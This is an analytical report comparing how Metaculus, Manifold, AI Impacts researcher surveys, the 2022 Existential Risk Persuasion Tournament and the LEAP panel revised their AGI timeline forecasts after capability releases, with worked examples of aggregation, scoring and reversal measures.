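# How quickly forecasting platforms, expert surveys and forecaster panels revised their AI forecasts after capability news

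## The sources compared and how a change in a forecast is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Since the mid-2010s, several organisations have tried to collect opinions systematically on whether and when it will arrive. They define the event, ask many people about it, and combine the answers into a single date or probability. Some of these forecasts can change within hours of a product launch, while others change only with the next survey. A fast change may mean that forecasters took in new evidence promptly, or that they overreacted to headlines, in which case the slower sources lost nothing by updating later.

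Five sources have enough dated values to compare: two forecasting websites open to anyone, a series of surveys of AI researchers, a one-off tournament, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters who answer every month. They produce their numbers in very different ways, and some apparent changes of opinion result from how the numbers are calculated.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website started by two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up and forecast, and forecasters can revise their forecasts any time before the question closes. On a question about a date, they use sliders to shape a probability curve over the possible dates.

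Two Metaculus questions matter most here. Question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2020), opened on 18 January 2020. Metaculus first titled it *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, but its criteria are weaker than the term AGI suggests. Question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2020), opened on 23 August 2020 and has stricter criteria. These include a single system reliably passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges converse with it through text, images and audio and try to identify it as a machine.

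The site's public figure is the community prediction. Metaculus computes it in four steps:

1. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person.
2. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, so that with N forecasters the oldest gets 1 and the newest gets N.
3. It gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, which rises steeply towards the newest.
4. It combines the weighted forecasts into one.

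The last step depends on the type of question. Metaculus staff have described the result as a time-weighted median, which is accurate for yes/no questions. For numerical questions, *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) describes a weighted combination of the individual probability curves. The median date on an AGI question is then the date by which the combined curve gives a 50% probability, which may differ from the median of forecasters' individual best guesses.

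The exponent is meant to make the weights fade over a number of forecasts that grows with the square root of N. Going back k places from the newest forecast divides the weight by roughly e^(k/(2√N)). Forecasters have therefore long quoted the rule of thumb that, on a question with N forecasters, about √N of them must forecast or update before the community prediction shifts substantially. With 298 forecasters, that is about 18 forecasts (√298 ≈ 17.3). Metaculus's current documentation still gives the rule in that form.

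Under the formula, the newest 18 of 298 forecasts carry about 43% of the total weight, and the newest 22 carry about half. Suppose the 280 older forecasts together put 50% on arrival before 2040, and the 18 new ones put 80% on it. The combined curve then puts about 63% before 2040 (0.57 × 50 + 0.43 × 80), and the median date moves earlier but stays later than the newcomers' own median. Question 3479 had 1,674 forecasters at the end of August 2025, which raises the number of new forecasts required to only about 41. The older half of the forecasts on that question carries less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight, so the total number of forecasters is a poor guide to how many forecasts materially affect the current median date.

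The community prediction can therefore move even if nobody has changed their mind. The documentation on withdrawing a forecast gives an example in which Alex stands at 80%, Bailey at 60% and Cedar at 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%. New forecasters can also move it, as can people who reaffirm, which means submitting their old forecast again. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* recommends reaffirming because recent forecasts weigh more. If a model launch brings people with early dates back to the page while people with late dates stay away, the median date moves earlier. It is debatable whether that is a revision of opinion, but it does revise the published forecast, which is the figure people usually quote.

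Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. On most questions this removes forgotten forecasts. But question 3479 closes on 1 January 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years, and a forecast from its first week could remain until 2038. On the AGI questions, only the weighting limits the influence of old forecasts.

The long closing date also weakens the reward for keeping a forecast up to date. Metaculus rewards forecasters mainly with points. According to its *Scores FAQ*, all the scores derive from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Forecasters therefore get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes in an 80% chance expects 28 points from saying 80% and only 21 from saying 90%. But the site averages scores over the whole planned life of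 a question, and counts zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. If weakly general AI arrived on 1 January 2030, about ten years out of 180 would count. A forecaster with the best possible curve from the first day would get roughly 10 points, against a maximum of 183 on a question that ran to its end. Metaculus also offers prize money, but it goes to the winners of tournaments. Points give forecasters little reason to keep updating an AGI forecast, and those who do so presumably have other reasons, such as an interest in the subject or the wish to be on record.

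### Manifold

Manifold is a market where users bet play money, called mana, instead of stating probabilities. Those who bet correctly profit in mana, which has limited use. Under the early terms, according to an EA Forum page, a newcomer started with 500 mana and could turn 100 mana into one dollar for charity.

A share in YES pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price works as a probability. A program called an automated market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares and trades with anyone, so traders need not wait for somebody to take the other side. Manifold's *Maniswap* describes the simplest version, in which the program keeps the product of the two holdings constant and calculates the probability as NO shares divided by all shares in the pool. If the pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares, the product is 6 and the probability is 2/5, or 40%. When a trader spends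 one dollar on YES, the program turns the dollar into one YES and one NO share, which brings the pool to 4 YES and 3 NO. It then gives the trader 2 YES shares to return the product to 6. The pool now holds 2 YES and 3 NO, so the probability is 60%.

One dollar moved the price by 20 percentage points because the pool was tiny. With 300 YES and 200 NO shares, the same dollar would move it by about a quarter of a point. The binary markets that users have created since 15 March 2022 use a refined formula with weights, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, but pool size matters in the same way.

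A busy yes/no market on Manifold can still be easy to move. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade* responds to a complaint from users about this. It explains that past trades do not directly add to current liquidity, because earlier buyers' shares are locked in. A new trader trades only against the pool and any standing offers from other users. One confident person can therefore shift a well-known market within seconds of an announcement. Others who think the new price is wrong can profit by trading against it, but the price is corrected only if someone finds the mana worth the effort.

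Manifold also hosts a copy of question 5121 with the same criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It is a poor comparison because the market has drawn few traders and displays an expected year, which is a mean. Forecasts of AGI have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean well past the median.

### Surveys, a tournament and a panel

The remaining three sources record opinion only when an organiser asks for it. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and offered $50 for taking part. It got 2,778 responses, from 15% of the addresses that worked. The payment did not depend on whether the forecasts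 proved right.

Half of those who got the question about human-level AI named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crosses 50%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which analyses a separate survey from 2019, instead combined the curves by taking medians of their parameters, and got a steeper overall curve but nearly the same 50% year. Both methods share a limitation. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so neither method allows for a chance that human-level AI never arrives.

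The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has run only once, from June to October 2022. Its participants were specialists and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics). For questions whose answers could not be checked for decades, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say.

The newest source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. In its first waves the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 people in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute mostly reports each group's median answer, and it intends to identify the most accurate individuals as questions resolve. It surveys the panel every month, but the topics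 change, so it does not measure any one forecast monthly. The first three waves covered general AI progress, then science, then adoption and social impact. A revision can be measured only when the institute repeats a question, as it has said it will for many of them.

The sources forecast different events. Question 5121 is about when a single system will pass a set of tests, while AI Impacts asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, HLMI) or, in another version, when every occupation could be fully automated (full automation of labor, FAOL). This report therefore measures each change within a single source and question, and compares those changes rather than the levels of the forecasts.

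### Lag, size and reversal

A reading is the value a forecast showed on a given day, and a revision is the difference between two readings of the same question. To connect a revision with an event, such as a model release, you need the last reading before the event and the first one after it. The lag is the time from the event to the first reading after it. The size of the revision is the number of years the median date moved. The median date is the date by which the source gives a 50% chance that AGI, however defined, has arrived.

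OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold could change the same day. The AI researchers could not register their views again until AI Impacts began its pilot on 11 October 2023, 315 days later. The tournament had closed a month before the release, so it has forecasts only from before ChatGPT, while LEAP has forecasts only from after it.

A snapshot source can establish only that opinion differed between two fielding periods, the days on which people were answering. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the middle of 2022 and again between 11 and 24 October 2023. ChatGPT, OpenAI's GPT-4 (released on 14 March 2023) and a great deal of press coverage appeared between the two surveys. If the second survey shows an earlier date than the first, the researchers may have shifted in the week after ChatGPT, gradually over fifteen months, or sharply in March with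 a partial retreat over the summer. The survey results would be the same in each case, so a lag of 315 days does not mean that the researchers took 315 days to react. Publication dates are even less useful for timing a change, since results can appear months after fielding. The results may also differ because different people answered, as AI Impacts recruited from twice as many venues in 2023 as in 2022. Only matched respondents, people who answered the same question both times, can rule out a change of sample.

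The lag is an imperfect measure on the platforms too, because it records only when a forecast could first have moved. The community prediction may need dozens more forecasts to finish moving, so a reading from the first evening after a launch can miss part of the change.

Reversal is the share of a revision that a later reading undoes. If the median date falls from 2040 to 2032 and a later reading puts it at 2034, two of the eight years have been undone, a reversal of 25%. Zero means that the revision held, and 100% means that the forecast returned to where it began. The measure does not account for the time between readings.

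### Median date and time remaining

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it, and never wavers from this. The chance that it has still not arrived after t years is 0.9^t. That reaches one half when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years.

On 1 January 2026 the median date is therefore around the end of July 2032. If AGI has not arrived by 1 January 2027 and the forecaster holds the same view, the median is again 6.6 years away, at the end of July 2033. The date will keep slipping by a year every year until AGI arrives. A newspaper could report each time that experts are pushing back their forecasts, even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI has not arrived.

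A forecaster's view can also change while the date stays the same. If our forecaster still said July 2032 on 1 January 2027, the time remaining (the median date minus the day of the reading) would have shrunk from 6.6 years to 5.6. A median 5.6 years away would imply a yearly chance of about 11.7%, up from 10%.

Each revision therefore needs two figures, the change in the median date and the change in the time remaining. Neither is correct in general. Someone who expects AGI at a definite point, say when a known series of computing clusters is completed, should hold the date fixed and let the time remaining run down. Someone who thinks of AGI as an unpredictable discovery should keep the time remaining roughly constant and let the date move later. The choice of figure can determine whether a revision counts as having been reversed. In the earlier example, the median fell from 2040 to 2032.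 If the 2032 forecast was made at the start of 2026 and was followed by a forecast of 2034 at the start of 2028, a quarter of the fall in the median date was reversed, but the time remaining was six years in both forecasts, so by that measure there was no reversal.

### Information and hype

A revision counts as information if it lasts and makes the forecast more accurate. It counts as hype if it predictably reverses or adds no accuracy. One reversal does not prove hype, because a sensible forecaster may move to an earlier date on good evidence in March and back to a later one on equally good evidence in September. But if a source regularly jumped after launches and then drifted back, an observer could have predicted the drift, and the forecasters should have too. A source can also be predictably slow. If it keeps moving in one direction for months after an event, its first revision was too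 small.

The forecaster with the constant 10% chance may seem to fail this test, because the median date slips predictably later in every year without AGI. An honest probability of a fixed event has no expected drift, which is why the formal test of belief movement uses probabilities. For example, on 1 January 2026 that forecaster gives AGI a 52.2% chance of arriving before the end of 2032. If 2026 passes without AGI, the figure falls to 46.9%; if AGI arrives that year, it rises to 100%. Weighted by their chances, 90% and 10%, the two outcomes average 52.2%, the starting figure.

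Accuracy is harder to measure because nobody can score a revision to question 3479 or 5121 until that question resolves. A forecast date that stays unchanged for three years may have been wrong the whole time. For now, evidence on accuracy has to come from narrower AI questions whose outcomes are already known.

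## 2016 to mid-2022: researchers' dates stayed put while the Metaculus date fell

In May 2016, two months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, AI Impacts and its academic partners asked 1,634 researchers when machines would outperform people at everything. All had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, answered between 3 May and 28 June. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061. A smaller group was asked instead about full automation of labor (FAOL) and put it 122 years away, in 2138.

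AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with almost the same questions. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the two conferences in 2021 and accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years between the surveys. Over the same period, AlphaGo's successors learned Go and chess without studying human games, and OpenAI built GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose on almost any subject.

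The dates below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The numbers in brackets are the years from the survey year to each date.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 (45 years) | 2060 (38 years) | 1 year earlier |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 (9 years) | 2029 (7 years) | 4 years later |
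| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 (122 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 26 years later |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 (20 years) | 2050 (28 years) | 14 years later |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey, which was AI Impacts' first figure, based on an aggregate of 36.6 years rounded to 37. The 2024 paper gives 2060 for the same survey because, according to a footnote, small code changes and better data cleaning shifted the aggregate slightly. This one-year difference is about as large as the change in the researchers' date between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which was one or two years depending on the version.

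The change looks larger when measured as time remaining instead of as a date. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016 (seven, with the corrected date), but six of those years had passed between the two surveys. Expressed as a constant yearly chance of HLMI, the forecast rose slightly, from about 1.5% to 1.8%.

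### Metaculus from early 2020 to July 2022

Nearly all the dated Metaculus readings from these years belong to question 3479, the weaker of the two AGI questions.

| Day of the reading | Question | Median date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 3479 (weak) | 2050 | about 30 years |
| August 2020 | 3479 (weak) | 2032 | about 12 years |
| October 2021 | 3479 (weak) | 2047 | about 26 years |
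| Around the end of March 2022 | 3479 (weak) | October 2042 | about 20.5 years |
| 18 April 2022 | 3479 (weak) | 2033 | about 11 years |
| 19 April 2022, 2 pm | 3479 (weak) | November 2032 | 10.6 years |
| 21 April 2022 | 3479 (weak) | 30 January 2032 | 9.8 years |
| 19 June 2022 | 3479 (weak) | 9 January 2029 | 6.6 years |
| 3 July 2022 | 3479 (weak) | 21 March 2029 | 6.7 years |
| Around the end of March 2022 | 5121 (strict) | mid-2057 | about 35 years |

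The readings from 19 April onwards come from a blogger's log, which *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) reproduces. The August 2020 and October 2021 values come from a forum user who looked back at them while discussing the 2022 drop. The first row and the two March 2022 rows come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article that needs to be dated before anyone can use it.

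That article puts weak AGI in January 2026, "about 25 years earlier" than in early 2020 (24 by its own figures). It most likely dates from late March or April 2023. It mentions the Microsoft researchers who thought they saw a glimpse of AGI in GPT-4, a claim they published on 22 March 2023. It also gives October 2042 as the reading from about a year before, and the median had moved off that date by mid-April 2022. The fall it reports therefore includes any change after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but most of the fall happened before ChatGPT. By 3 July 2022 the median had already covered about 21 of the 24 years. Even counting only from October 2042, about 13.5 of the following 17 years came before that July.

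The Metaculus date dropped by some 18 years between early 2020 and August of that year, a period that included OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 on 28 May. The drop is poor evidence of how forecasters responded to GPT-3, because only about 20 people had forecast at the start and there are no readings from the days around the release to show how much of the drop came after it. By October 2021 the median had climbed back to 2047, reversing about 83% of the drop, or a little under 80% when measured by time remaining. The forum user who recalled these values wondered whether the climb reflected the absence of a GPT-4.

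The April 2022 drop was faster and lasted at least until July. Three results had come out in little more than a week. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper (29 March) argued that developers were training language models inefficiently and could get more from the same computing power. Google's PaLM (4 April), a very large language model, could explain jokes and solve word problems, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (6 April) drew pictures from written descriptions. Early that month the median went from 2043 to 2039 within about a week. By 18 April it stood at 2033, which *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a column in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, called the sharpest correction in the question's history. On the afternoon of the 19th it moved another five months in less than three hours.

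The Metaculus date fell by three more years between 21 April and 19 June. DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and steer a robot arm, on 12 May. Gato was directly relevant to Question 3479, which requires one unified system to pass all its tests. But there are no readings from the days before and after 12 May, so it is unclear how much of the three-year drop, if any, was due to Gato.

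### New evidence, new forecasters or panic

*Mantic Monday* doubted the obvious explanation. Its writer did not think the new systems were bigger breakthroughs than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and counted four or five equally exciting events in the past decade, so it seemed odd that these ones should halve the remaining time. The column also pointed out that the median had already been at 2033 in 2020, so the forecasters had, for the moment, only returned to an old opinion.

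*Mantic Monday* offered another possible cause: an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's opinions and then mistake the agreement for independent evidence. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the dangers of AI. At the start of April Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist there, announced that he now expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. He gave little new argument about dates, but his tone alarmed people. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, a post addressed to the leaders of the effective altruism movement, shows some of that alarm; its writer retracted it on 10 April as rash and ill-conceived.

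The pool of forecasters on the question had also changed, growing from 284 to 354 in about a month, with some 60 arriving within a few days. Under Metaculus's weighting formula, the newest 60 of 354 forecasts carry about 83% of the total weight. If the newcomers forecast last and nobody else updated, they could have set the median almost by themselves. Earlier forecasters were surely updating too, and the published median does not separate the two groups.

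The drop may not have come only from an influx of excited newcomers. In July 2020 Metaculus opened a question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first...* (2020), on what date for AGI the site's best forecasters would give on that day. The strict AGI question did not exist yet, so this one presumably refers to question 3479. It resolved at June 2030, about fifteen months later than the whole crowd's date that week but far earlier than any date the crowd had given before April. This shows that forecasters with good records also expected an early date by July, but without an earlier reading for the same group, we can't tell whether they had changed their minds.

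When the same question closed on 26 April 2022, the median forecast of its 81 participants was May 2035, while the current date on question 3479 was around the beginning of 2032. Either they expected about three years of the drop to reverse by July, or many of them had not come back to update. The date did not rebound, and the result was earlier than the middle half of their distribution, which ran from May 2031 to October 2040.

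### Did the break come in December 2021?

In March 2023, commenters on a LessWrong post by Chris_Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, argued about when the date on the strict question, 5121, began to fall. The timing matters because the spring 2022 releases cannot have started a decline that was already under way. Gabe M drew a straight line through the forecasts that fell by 5.5 years for every year that passed. Another commenter, gwern, saw an inverted V, with the date moving later throughout 2021 and then falling sharply from about December. This puzzled him because he could remember nothing pivotal in December, whereas Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2 could have explained a turn in or after February 2022.

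Gabe M then fitted a line only to forecasts from 2022 onwards. The predicted date fell by 16 years per year, and extending the line put the arrival of AGI on 31 October 2023. A third commenter, dsj, objected that the choice of model can predetermine the conclusion. The same points could also show one steep update in early 2022 with little movement since. Nobody could date the break to a specific month, because some forecasts made in early 2022 predicted later dates for AGI than some made in late 2021.

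The arithmetic supports dsj's reading. If a series is level for a long time, drops in a single day, and then stays level for eleven months, a least-squares fit of two joined straight lines puts the bend five and a half months before the drop, because the second line has to start falling early to fit the lower values. A sudden drop in mid-April 2022 would therefore produce a bend around the beginning of November 2021 in data ending in March 2023. gwern was judging by eye, but anyone who reads a step as an inverted V will tend to date it too early.

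The readings on the weak question suggest some movement before April, though not much. The median came forward by four or five years between October 2021 and the end of March 2022, then by more than ten in the next few weeks. dsj suggested that the earlier, slower shift came from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers and was starting to attract attention around that time. Another possible cause is the debate on LessWrong between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would take off, which began in November 2021. *Mantic Monday* credits it with moving a related Metaculus question by a few percent.

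So even if the December date is right for the strict question, it explains only the start of the decline. The large move on the weak question came in April, when the three releases and Yudkowsky's announcement fell within the same ten days. To tell their effects apart, we would need to know which forecasters changed their predictions and what they had been reading. A more detailed record of the median would not help much.

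### Why the survey hardly moved

The researchers began answering the survey on 12 June 2022, 67 days after DALL-E 2 and a month after Gato. By then, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI had already fallen by more than a decade. The researchers could have seen the same releases, so the survey's timing does not explain why their dates stayed put.

But the later survey's respondents were mostly different people from those of 2016. AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the 2021 authors, a group 2.6 times the size of the whole 2016 list. Even if everyone on the 2016 list had still been publishing, they could have made up only about a fifth of the new one. In 2016, seniority and citations did not predict a researcher's HLMI date, but the region of their first degree did. The aggregate forecast was 30 years for those with a first degree from Asia and 74 years for those with one from North America.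 A change in the mix of respondents could therefore have hidden a real shift towards earlier dates only if the mix had moved towards those with North American degrees.

*Forecasting AI Progress* has the only data from this period on the same people answering twice. Forty-nine people answered the same HLMI question in 2016 and in late 2019, and their combined date went from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the change is not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that changes in who responded hid a move to earlier dates. New respondents in 2019 gave a combined date of 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 survey under the same method of calculation, though their question used a somewhat easier definition of human-level AI.

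All of those answers predate GPT-3. In 2022 AI Impacts gave returning participants their old questions again so that it could compare the same people over time, but it published its 2022 results without that comparison. So for the years that matter most, nobody can tell whether a change in the results came from researchers changing their minds or from different researchers answering.

Respondents' answers also vary so widely that an average can hide large changes. Grace remarked that nearly every combination of year and probability has some respondent who more or less endorses it. Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents are sure HLMI will arrive by 2045, another 40 are sure it will not arrive before 2090, and the remaining 20 are spread around 2060. If the first 40 all move their date forward to 2030, the average probability for 2060 and the 50% date both stay the same.

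If the more optimistic researchers had shortened their timelines in the way Metaculus forecasters did, the 10% date should have moved earlier. Instead it moved later, from 2025 to 2029. I would not read much into the four-year delay itself, since by 2022 the old date was only three years away and the optimists of 2016 had good reason to abandon it.

Noise in the answers could still hide smaller changes. In 2022 the people who named years for given probabilities put HLMI 29 years away, and those who gave probabilities for given years put it 46 years away. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every job, yet the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates grew from 77 years to 104, as FAOL moved 26 years later and HLMI moved one year earlier. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so part of this may be chance. But a researcher's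 date evidently depended far more on the wording of the question than on the six years of progress between the surveys.

The remaining explanation, that most researchers had not changed their minds about HLMI, is the simplest and fits the figures best. They had changed their minds about narrower milestones. In the 2019 survey, 13 of 18 had earlier dates than in 2016, even though the new wording required someone to achieve the feat publicly, not merely to be capable of it. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. Yet respondents' milestone dates had no significant correlation with their dates for human-level AI. They seem to have revised their forecasts for individual tasks as language models progressed, but not their forecasts for human-level AI.

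This weakens the contrast with Metaculus. Question 3479 is a short list of tasks, including the mathematics section of a college entrance exam and an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The fall in its date resembles the researchers' revisions of their milestones more than it contradicts their steady HLMI date. The strict question is closer to HLMI, and the LessWrong plot suggests that its date also fell in 2022. But its one dated reading from before the drop, mid-2057, can't be compared with one from summer 2022 because none is available, so it is unknown how far the two groups had moved apart on full human-level AI before ChatGPT.

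## The 2022 tournament, which closed a month before ChatGPT

The last detailed AI forecasts from before ChatGPT come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to 31 October 2022. The 169 participants made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. These well-prepared forecasters gave their final answers about seven months after the release of DALL-E 2 and PaLM.

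The tournament's full report counts 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risk generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The report's breakdown adds up to 80, so Hadshar's post most likely has the two numbers swapped, which would mean there were 89 superforecasters. The experts were not representative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

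*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament with four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. After that, the two types argued with each other. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, though about half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

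For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers promised prizes for accuracy once the answers were known. For long-run questions, they rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had set out this method, called reciprocal scoring, that March. The hope is that the best guess at other careful people's answers will be close to the best guess at the truth. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations, to encourage participants to help improve each other's forecasts.

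### The AI forecasts

The main question on AI dates asked when a single system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test, questions from many fields of expertise, interview-level programming problems, and learning *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The tournament called this advanced AI. Another question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. Hadshar gives the median answers:

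| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 5% and 95% chance of advanced AI | 2035 and 2120 | 2029 and 2097 | 2029 and 2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The 9% often quoted as the experts' forecast in the 2030 row, against 1% for superforecasters, comes from only five AI experts who answered the Bostrom question. Among experts of all kinds, 12 to 15 people, the median was 3%. The advanced AI date has a somewhat firmer basis, with answers from at least 32 superforecasters and 23 experts, nine of them in AI. The Bostrom question also depends on Bostrom's own judgement and on his stating it publicly, so a forecaster could expect AGI by 2030 and still give a low probability.

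Hadshar ranks the advanced AI question as harder than Metaculus's weak AGI question and easier than its strict one, so the tournament's forecasts can be compared with Metaculus's from the same day. On 31 October 2022, Metaculus forecast weak AGI for 2028 and strict AGI for 2040. Forecasters who agreed with Metaculus would have put advanced AI between those years. The tournament's experts put it at least six years after 2040, and its superforecasters put it 20 years after. Nearly all of the superforecasters' disagreement with Metaculus therefore predated ChatGPT, and it can't have come from one group reading the news sooner.

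The same comparison also gives dates for the strict question, which has no reading from the summer of 2022. The median fell by about 17 years, from mid-2057 at the end of March to 2040 at the end of October. So the Metaculus crowd had also sharply revised its forecast for something close to full human-level AI in the months before ChatGPT, although we can't tell from two readings how much of the fall came in April.

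### Four months of argument

Most sources in this comparison show that opinions changed but not what changed them. The tournament is different because its organisers set out to make participants argue. Hadshar reports how the standard deviation of their forecasts, a measure of spread around the average, changed between the start and the end.

| Change in the spread of forecasts | Superforecasters | AI experts |
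|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | down 38% | up 35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | down 42% | up 207% |

The superforecasters clearly moved towards each other. That doesn't show whether their typical date moved, or in which direction, since the spread also shrinks when people at 2040 and people at 2090 both move to the middle. Nor does it prove that anyone found a better argument. Superforecasters have reason to defer to colleagues with excellent records. Reciprocal scoring also gave them an incentive to think hard about what the others would say, and some of that thinking may have influenced their own forecasts.

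The rise among AI experts is much weaker evidence, because it comes from only nine people. Suppose their dates were 2030, 2035, 2040, 2043, 2046, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2080. If only the last person changes their date, from 2080 to 2099, the standard deviation goes up by about 35% while the median stays at 2046. The Bostrom question had only five people, so an even smaller change could triple the spread. Dropouts could have had a similar effect if the final measure covered fewer people than the first. The rise therefore doesn't show that debate made the experts disagree more.

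The organisers had hoped that the experts and superforecasters would come to agree. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an article in Astral Codex Ten, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce good joint forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views, despite the rewards for sharing good arguments.

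Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Two findings support this. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, even though the scoring rewarded accurate guesses. Some participants later offered more mundane explanations, saying that by the time the two camps met, everyone had been taking part for months, the rules no longer required anybody to post, and written comment threads were a poor way to work through such a large disagreement.

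In at least one case, discussion moved the experts' forecasts in the wrong direction. Their initial forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run were far above the superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. One argument for low figures was that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the final medians for 2024 as $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. The research group Epoch later estimated that the cost had already reached $60 million in 2023.

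In the spring of 2022, the weak Metaculus date moved by more than ten years in a few weeks. The tournament then ran through a quieter period, when the same date came forward by little more than a year at most. It is therefore about as close as 2022 offers to a test of whether argument changes forecasts without dramatic news. People who already thought alike moved closer together, but the two camps stayed where they were.

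That is good evidence that argument between settled opponents causes little revision. It does not tell us much about whether news would have worked better on the same people, because the tournament did not collect their forecasts again after a major release. The April drop on Metaculus was not a clean test of news either, because Yudkowsky's announcement and an influx of new forecasters may also have contributed. The tournament's fixed membership ruled out such an influx.

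### How the forecasts scored in 2025

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes. Three concern benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages. The fourth is a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached that score in July 2025.

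| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

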